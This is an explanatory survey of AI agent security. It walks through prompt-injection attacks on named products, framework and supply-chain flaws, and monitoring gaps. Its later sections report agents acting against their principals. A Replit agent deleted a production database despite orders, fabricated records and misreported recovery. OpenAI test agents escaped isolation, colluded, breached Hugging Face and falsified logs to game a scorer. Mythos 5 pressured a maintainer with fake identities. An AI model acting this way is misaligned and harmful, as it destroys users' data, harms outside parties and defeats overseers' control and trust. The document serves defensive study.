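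*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes failures in a simpler task, assigning threats to STRIDE's six categories. Some answers invented a category or cited nonexistent references, and others contradicted their own label in the explanation. It concludes that nobody should rely on the models it tested to do threat modeling unsupervised. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than o1, o3 or GPT-5, so these results probably understate what current tools can do.

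Better models would still be hard to score. Hernan and colleagues wrote that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, and *ThreMoLIA* (2025), the proposal for the tool that Adamov and colleagues later tested, still found no agreed benchmark. A trial needs a list of right answers, which may come from a catalog, a panel of experts or the makers of a deliberately vulnerable application. It can then measure how many of the listed threats a person or tool found. When a model suggests a plausible threat that is not on the list, the researchers must ignore or investigate it.

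Mbaka and Tuma think investigating threats is a large part of what makes threat modeling slow. There is no accepted definition of when an analysis is finished, so people keep going back over the same material to check whether a threat is realistic and whether they have forgotten any. For a planned experiment, Mbaka and Tuma mixed real threats with bogus ones. In one bogus threat, an outsider with no account submits code to a project on GitHub. It is bogus because the project's owner can turn on protections that prevent it. Mbaka and Tuma expected people who trusted a language model's first answer to accept more threats like this one. A longer list of threats from a tool is useful only if someone who understands the system has time to check it.

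## What has been found by checking agents against older kinds of attack?

Most attacks in catalogs such as CAPEC are older than AI agents, but agents are also software, so an analyst can check whether each attack would work on them. An attack may work just as it does on other programs, or it may work in a changed form because a language model now makes a choice that fixed code used to make. If something blocks the attack, the analyst should be able to name the obstacle, so that someone will notice if it goes away.

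Most published studies follow only one class of attack or look closely at only a few products. Their evidence ranges from possible flaws in a mock environment to break-ins on real servers.

### Eleven attacks and five old principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from principles that engineers already applied to operating systems and browsers. Two of them are familiar from system-level defenses: least privilege limits what a component can do, and secure information flow limits where data can go. Tamper resistance means that nothing untrusted can alter the parts that enforce security. Complete mediation means checking every request, with no way around the check. The last principle, "human weak link", is that a design must allow for people who misread a permission prompt or configure a policy badly. The paper marks which of these principles each of eleven attacks on real products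 violated:

| Target | What the attack did | Principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Least privilege, mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent | Exposed the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, second attack | Leaked stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory | Leaked the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
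| Amp, a coding agent | Changed the agent's settings to run unauthorized commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Took over a user's account | Mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools that use a model | Sent hostile control codes to the user's terminal | Mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copied personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Information flow, human weak link |
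| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked credentials from the developer's computer | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Leaked secret keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Agents that operate a computer | Tricked the agent into running a hostile command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

In the Claude Code attack, instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out with a command normally used to test network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it ran this one without asking. The paper classes the attack as a failure of least privilege, because the agent did not need constant access to every command with any settings, and of information flow control, because secret data reached an unknown server. Requiring approval for that command would have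 given the user a chance to stop the leak even if the model still obeyed the hidden instructions.

All eleven attacks in the table violated secure information flow, so that principle can't help a developer decide which problem to fix first. The table also omits some violations that the written descriptions include, those of least privilege for ChatGPT's memory and of complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor.

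The team chose the eleven cases, and ten come from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the team's affiliations. All eleven begin with instructions that an attacker planted where the agent would read them. The table therefore supports the paper's argument that ordinary engineering could have limited the damage from prompt injection. It can't show how agents fare against old attacks without injection, because it includes no such cases.

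In several of the attacks, however, the second step was a familiar kind of attack. The DeepSeek attack used cross-site scripting to steal the token that kept the user logged in. The attack on Amp resembled privilege escalation, since the agent could edit the settings that were supposed to restrict it.

### Both kinds of attack in one experiment

In *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven language models in mock finance and healthcare applications. Some scenarios used direct or indirect prompt injection. Others altered the data in a tool request, added an unauthorized tool, intercepted messages between parts of the system, or were meant to exhaust its resources.

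They compared two ways of connecting a model to its tools. With function calling, the agent's own program describes the tools to the model and runs them. With MCP, a separate server runs them.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the model | 59% | 68.3% |
| Attacks on the surrounding software | 88% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

Someone who tested only attacks on the model would have concluded that function calling was safer, whereas the overall rates favor MCP. The overall rates are close to a plain average of the two rows above them, so they depend on how much weight each kind of attack gets. If w is the weight given to attacks on the model, the two designs come out equal when

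59w + 88(1 − w) = 68.3w + 57(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.77. Function calling would look safer in any test that gave attacks on the model more than about 77% of the weight, even if nobody changed either design.

The 88% figure also depends on a strong attacker. Some of the attacks on function calling required intercepting the agent's connection to its model, which is closer to what Dolev and Yao's attacker could do than what a stranger with an email account could. Similar attacks on MCP required breaking into the server that ran the tools.

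Attempts to overload the system never succeeded by themselves, because the cloud providers' safeguards blocked them. Some got through when the team combined them with prompt injection.

The most striking result is that attacks with several stages succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, compared with about half for simple attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, in which each stage runs only if the one before it succeeded:

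success rate of a chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a stage works once the earlier ones have. No p can be greater than 1, so adding a stage can't raise the overall chance of success. Yet in one configuration, success rose from 35% for one stage to 95% for five. Either the longer chains had much easier first stages, or the judge counted something other than completing every stage. The paper also gives conflicting success rates for simple attacks on MCP, 60% in one part and 38.7% in another.

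The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had also helped write the attacks, though it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300 cases. Gasmi and colleagues used default settings without extra defenses, and the models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact rates, but the reversal between the two designs is a useful warning against testing only one kind of attack.

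### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine which of its permissions to use for whom. Hardy favored having users pass the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would not use its own permission on their behalf.

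An agent is a deputy with many permissions. In the attack on ChatGPT Operator, the attacker couldn't log in to the other website as the user, but Operator was already logged in. A stranger who manipulates an agent may also be able to choose the whole action, whereas Hardy's user could only fill in a file name.

The problem can also arise without planted text, when an agent with few permissions asks one with more permissions to act for it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a system called SEAgent that treats this as a kind of confused deputy and tracks how requests and data pass between agents. Another system, PORTICO, gives an agent permission for one part of a job and withdraws it when that part is finished, which is closer to Hardy's remedy.

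An agent can also exploit ordinary software as the deputy. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in 2026, they had no direct access to the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a software package download service did have access and sent requests on their behalf.

Checking each action against a policy can work well in tests. Rashidi reports in a survey that one such system, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy, provided that nobody compromised the checker. But the systems in the survey all rely on someone to write a sound policy, and people often don't. ShellSieve, another project in the survey, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

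### A change between check and use

A program may check that a file is safe and then open it. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. One standard fix is to combine the check and the use into a single step that nothing can interrupt.

An agent takes a similar risk when it finds Thursday free on a calendar and then books a meeting. The model must process the first result before requesting the next action, which leaves time for the calendar to change. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two such steps in a mock Slack environment.

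They built their test from AgentDojo but removed the prompt injections. They kept the 66 user tasks that required at least two tool calls, and checked by hand whether a later step relied on data an earlier step had read. They judged 56 of these tasks potentially vulnerable, without attacking the agent. A real attacker would also need a way to change the right calendar, file or message at the right moment.

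The old remedy of fusing two tools into one worked best, cutting the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting users' requests to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automated monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

With all three remedies together, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. It is unclear why both figures are so far below the 83% of original plans (55 of 66) that were vulnerable. They may include only the flaws that the monitor caught.

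Fusing tools also limits agents more than ordinary programs, because it saves time by removing the model's chance to consider the first result. For example, an agent that has to read a contract before deciding whether to sign it can't do both in one step.

Rashidi sees the same pattern in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust an unfamiliar project. Older versions could run the project's code before the user answered, and a separate flaw let a hostile project send out data in that time, including the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic has fixed both. In these cases the program acted before the check was complete, whereas the flaws that Lilienthal and Hong studied required something to change after a check.

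### Old flaws in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies ready-made code for running the agent's loop, saving progress and connecting tools. A flaw in one framework can therefore affect many agents. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point discussed eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks from LangChain, Microsoft, Google and others.

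Most of the flaws belonged to familiar classes, according to Morphic's *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which draws on The Register's report of the talk. They included path traversal and unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns saved data back into working objects without ensuring that the data can't run code. Another was server-side request forgery, a confused deputy attack in which an attacker gets a server to contact a machine the attacker can't reach.

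One attack affected LangGraph, a framework that saves an agent's progress so that it can resume later. Some applications let users filter the saved history, and LangGraph put part of the filter into a database command without treating it as data. This allowed SQL injection, which parameterized queries are meant to prevent. An attacker could use the flaw, without manipulating a model, to produce a forged record. LangGraph would then restore the record and run the attacker's code.

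Check Point says the attack worked only on self-hosted agents that used certain databases and let users control the filters. LangChain's managed service was not affected, and updates have fixed the flaws. LangGraph gets more than 50 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many agents were exposed.

The attack on Microsoft Agent Framework began with prompt injection. One user's text could place hostile data in a saved session, and if another user returned to an earlier point in that session, the framework would restore the data and run malicious code on the server. Microsoft strengthened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty. It did not issue a CVE because the product was not yet generally available, so a study that counts CVEs would miss this flaw.

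Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, concludes from the talk that the bug is the framework rather than prompt injection. That goes too far, since the talk's title describes the work as "Post-Injection Exploitation", which implies that an injection comes first.

Fixing the frameworks would not be enough either. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application with two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and ran the same attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure designs, misconfiguration and unsafe connections to tools rather than from the frameworks. This is compatible with Check Point's findings. Porat and Tal examined the frameworks' code, while Unit 42 attacked finished applications, so the two teams were likely to find different problems.

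The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents, and its rules excluded jailbreaks and other manipulation of a model that crossed no security boundary. Contestants could use a hostile web page or code repository, so prompt injection was allowed if it led to crossing such a boundary. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, although the makers of Claude Code and Codex already knew about several of the flaws in those two products.

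Attackers have also used ordinary flaws against real systems. Forkast, a news site, reports that the security company Sysdig observed attacks on Langflow that began on 25 June 2026. A faulty permission check let anyone with an account run another user's workflow. The attackers combined this with a second flaw to collect keys for AI models and cloud services. These attacks are better evidence of danger than a contest or a conference talk, and nothing in the report describes manipulating a model.

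### Compromised components

The LiteLLM backdoor of March 2026 was a conventional supply-chain attack, since the attackers did not have to fool any agent. LiteLLM was an attractive target partly because it often has access to the keys for several model providers. Check Point also describes a separate, ordinary flaw in LiteLLM, an SQL injection vulnerability in its authentication code.

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through a service called Postmark, though Postmark had not made it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that after fifteen harmless versions, the package had begun secretly copying outgoing messages to an outside address. The agent did what the user asked and the email arrived as expected, so a more robust model would not have prevented the copying.

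This was also a change between check and use, over a much longer period. A developer could have inspected an early version, found nothing wrong, and later installed the hostile one as a routine update. The usual precaution is to stay on an inspected version until someone has examined the next one, and it works as well for agents as for other software.

Agents add a new form of the attack because their components include text as well as code. The OpenClaw skill that recommended malware and the hostile tool descriptions in MCPTox both used plain language to influence a model. A scanner that looks for malicious code could easily miss them.

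### What an injection benchmark would catch

Many of these findings violate AgentDojo's assumptions about honest users and working tools, or involve software that it doesn't contain:

| Finding | Older class | Did the attack require manipulating a model? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's saved history | SQL injection and unsafe deserialization | No |
| Langflow | Faulty permission check | No |
| LiteLLM and postmark-mcp | Supply-chain compromise | No |
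| Claude Code's trust prompt | Action before a check was complete | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Unsafe deserialization | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Cross-site scripting | Yes |
| Amp | Privilege escalation | Yes |
| ChatGPT Operator | Confused deputy | Yes |

A benchmark could miss even some attacks that began with injection. AgentDojo might have recorded the attack on Microsoft's framework as unsuccessful, because the damage happened when the software restored a saved session, and the agent did not necessarily have to misuse a tool.

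In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) argues that prompt injection is often "a delivery mechanism rather than a vulnerability", and that developers who confuse the two fix the wrong things. This argument fits the DeepSeek attack well, since a website should not run a script just because it appears in a model's answer. It fits the Operator attack less well, since a browsing agent is supposed to visit websites, read the user's accounts and fill in forms.

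A list of old attacks also has limits. It omits attacks that nobody has described yet, and published examples tend to be attacks that worked, so they can't show what share of old attacks would fail against a typical agent.

Resemblances to older attacks are also easy to find after the fact, and the older fixes may not work for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares several of its cases to a buffer overflow, in which excess input spills into neighboring memory and can run as code. Processors can mark parts of memory as data that must never run, but developers have no equally reliable way to mark part of a context window as data that the model must never treat as instructions.

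A catalog of attacks also leaves out harm that no attacker caused. If an email assistant misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, the user loses the mail, but the mistake won't match any entry.

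## What is missed when the harm has no outside attacker?

In the usual prompt-injection threat model, an outside adversary plants text for the agent to read. This model doesn't cover harm that an agent causes by mistake or by pursuing its assigned goal in a way nobody authorized. At least three serious incidents in 2025 and 2026 began without an outside attacker.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, ran a twelve-day experiment with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had explicitly told it to change nothing. According to Help Net Security, it also made up thousands of records. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it manually (Fortune, *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025).

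Replit itself investigated the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act and, according to NDTV, a postmortem to establish what had happened. The decision to separate the databases suggests that one cause was the agent's ability to change live data while doing development work. That doesn't explain why the model deleted the data after Lemkin had told it to leave everything alone.

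A prompt-injection benchmark would hardly have registered an agent deleting live data without an attacker. In AgentDojo's tests without an attack, an agent that wiped a database would score no worse than one that gave up on the task. Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 definition of a threat covered accidents. STPA-Sec examines when each command would be dangerous, so an analyst using it would have had to consider what a delete command could do to live data.

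### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment and attack a practice target through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best.

The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its employees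 wrote the report with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automated scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

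METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the answers might have deterred agents from trying to steal them, but it would not have helped against agents that already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer. METR based its conclusion on the agents' written reasoning, which also shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

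OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded similar behavior. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

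Only OpenAI has investigated the role of training, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded that question from the outside investigation. The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

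OpenAI's threat model included agents that tried to make unauthorized connections, since its network controls were meant to stop them, but OpenAI had not expected separate agents to cooperate. It now advises other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The threat model was more familiar for Hugging Face, because the agents were outsiders with stolen credentials.

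The messages between agents make it harder to distinguish an outside attack from an agent's own misbehavior. METR notes that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote the text. A defense that restricts whose instructions an agent follows might have kept some agents from joining the attack, but it would not have stopped the ones that started it.

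### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing models on two cybersecurity challenges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this time the problem was not a failure of isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

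AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 also planted a prompt injection aimed at other coding assistants, so in this case the agent itself was the outside attacker.

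Again, the tasks had no apparent solution, this time because AISI had set them up incorrectly. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people). AISI said it had not been clear that models needed this instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended.

At first AISI did not know whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. It replayed the scenario for an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is good evidence that the model did not simply mistake a real person for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested,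 so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A threat model would have covered this case only if it included strangers among the people to protect. Prompt-injection benchmarks mostly test for harm to the agent's user, but the user here was AISI, which was not the target.

The two 2026 incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, so they don't show how often released products would do the same. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to the company's 30 July report of three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. METR has documented dozens of incidents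 across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Two groups with different assumptions

Security teams have traditionally defended systems against outsiders, while AI safety researchers have studied the model itself as a possible source of harm. Safety researchers might put a model in a simulated workplace to see whether it deceives its employer given the chance. Security specialists might try to break into the same simulated workplace. Each group can do its job well and still assume that the other is watching for an agent that escapes its environment.

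The events before the Hugging Face attack suggest how this can go wrong. In May a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised them not to bother stopping it. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They removed the agents' access, blocked the flaw and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents soon found another way out.

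This was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for such flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were. OpenAI had a program that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it focused on coding agents used inside the company rather than on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

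Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Only on 20 July did OpenAI find evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* argues that companies cannot leave safety and security to separate teams once agents act on live data by themselves. In its example, Lemkin's Replit agent deleted a database with no attacker involved, but an attacker who took over the agent through prompt injection could have used the same permissions to do the same thing. An article in Cyber Security News describes this as one overly permissive design choice that is both a safety flaw and a security gap. OWASP wants companies to handle safety and security together in monitoring and incident response.

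This is convincing about who should be responsible, but accidents and attackers still call for different evidence. Suppose two independent safeguards each miss 1% of harmful actions. An accidental deletion would get past both with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 times. An attacker who finds a gap in each safeguard can get past both every time. Records of ordinary use are therefore good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attackers. Conversely, a test in which experts eventually defeat an agent shows that an attack is possible, but not how often the agent will delete something unprompted.

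An agent that pursues a goal too hard may have no wish to harm anyone, but it keeps looking for gaps as an attacker would. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange the longer they were allowed to work, so an error rate from short sessions could badly understate the risk in long ones.

To prevent a repeat, developers also need evidence about the model's motives. A bank can improve its locks without knowing why a burglar steals, but a developer has to know what led a model to misbehave in order to retrain it. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives and how training produced them, preferably with independent researchers.

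That kind of investigation depends on reliable records, and an agent may have tampered with them. METR found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples it noticed were small tests, apparently meant to help the agent fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a different set of logs or a different kind of tampering.

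### Do limits on actions cover both?

Some system-level defenses work against both accidents and attackers. If Lemkin's agent had been unable to write to the production database, the data would have been safe from both a mistaken command and an injected one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes this kind of defense, which restricts actions whatever their cause.

Someone still has to specify the right limit. Lemkin clearly told the model to change nothing, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction. A vaguer request, such as to clean up old records, is harder to enforce because a rule that permits deletion also permits the agent to delete the wrong records.

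The AISI test is harder still, because opening an account and submitting code to a public project are normal things for a coding agent to do. They were harmful here because the code was malicious and the identities were fake. Blocking the agents from the internet entirely would have prevented the test AISI wanted to run, so it is instead adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring. A person or another model will therefore have to judge some of what the agents do.

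Limits on an agent's actions also do little to stop it from telling its user something false. Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's records of flaws and harms, and Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover his data. No rule about files or networks would have prevented that answer. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recovering the data.
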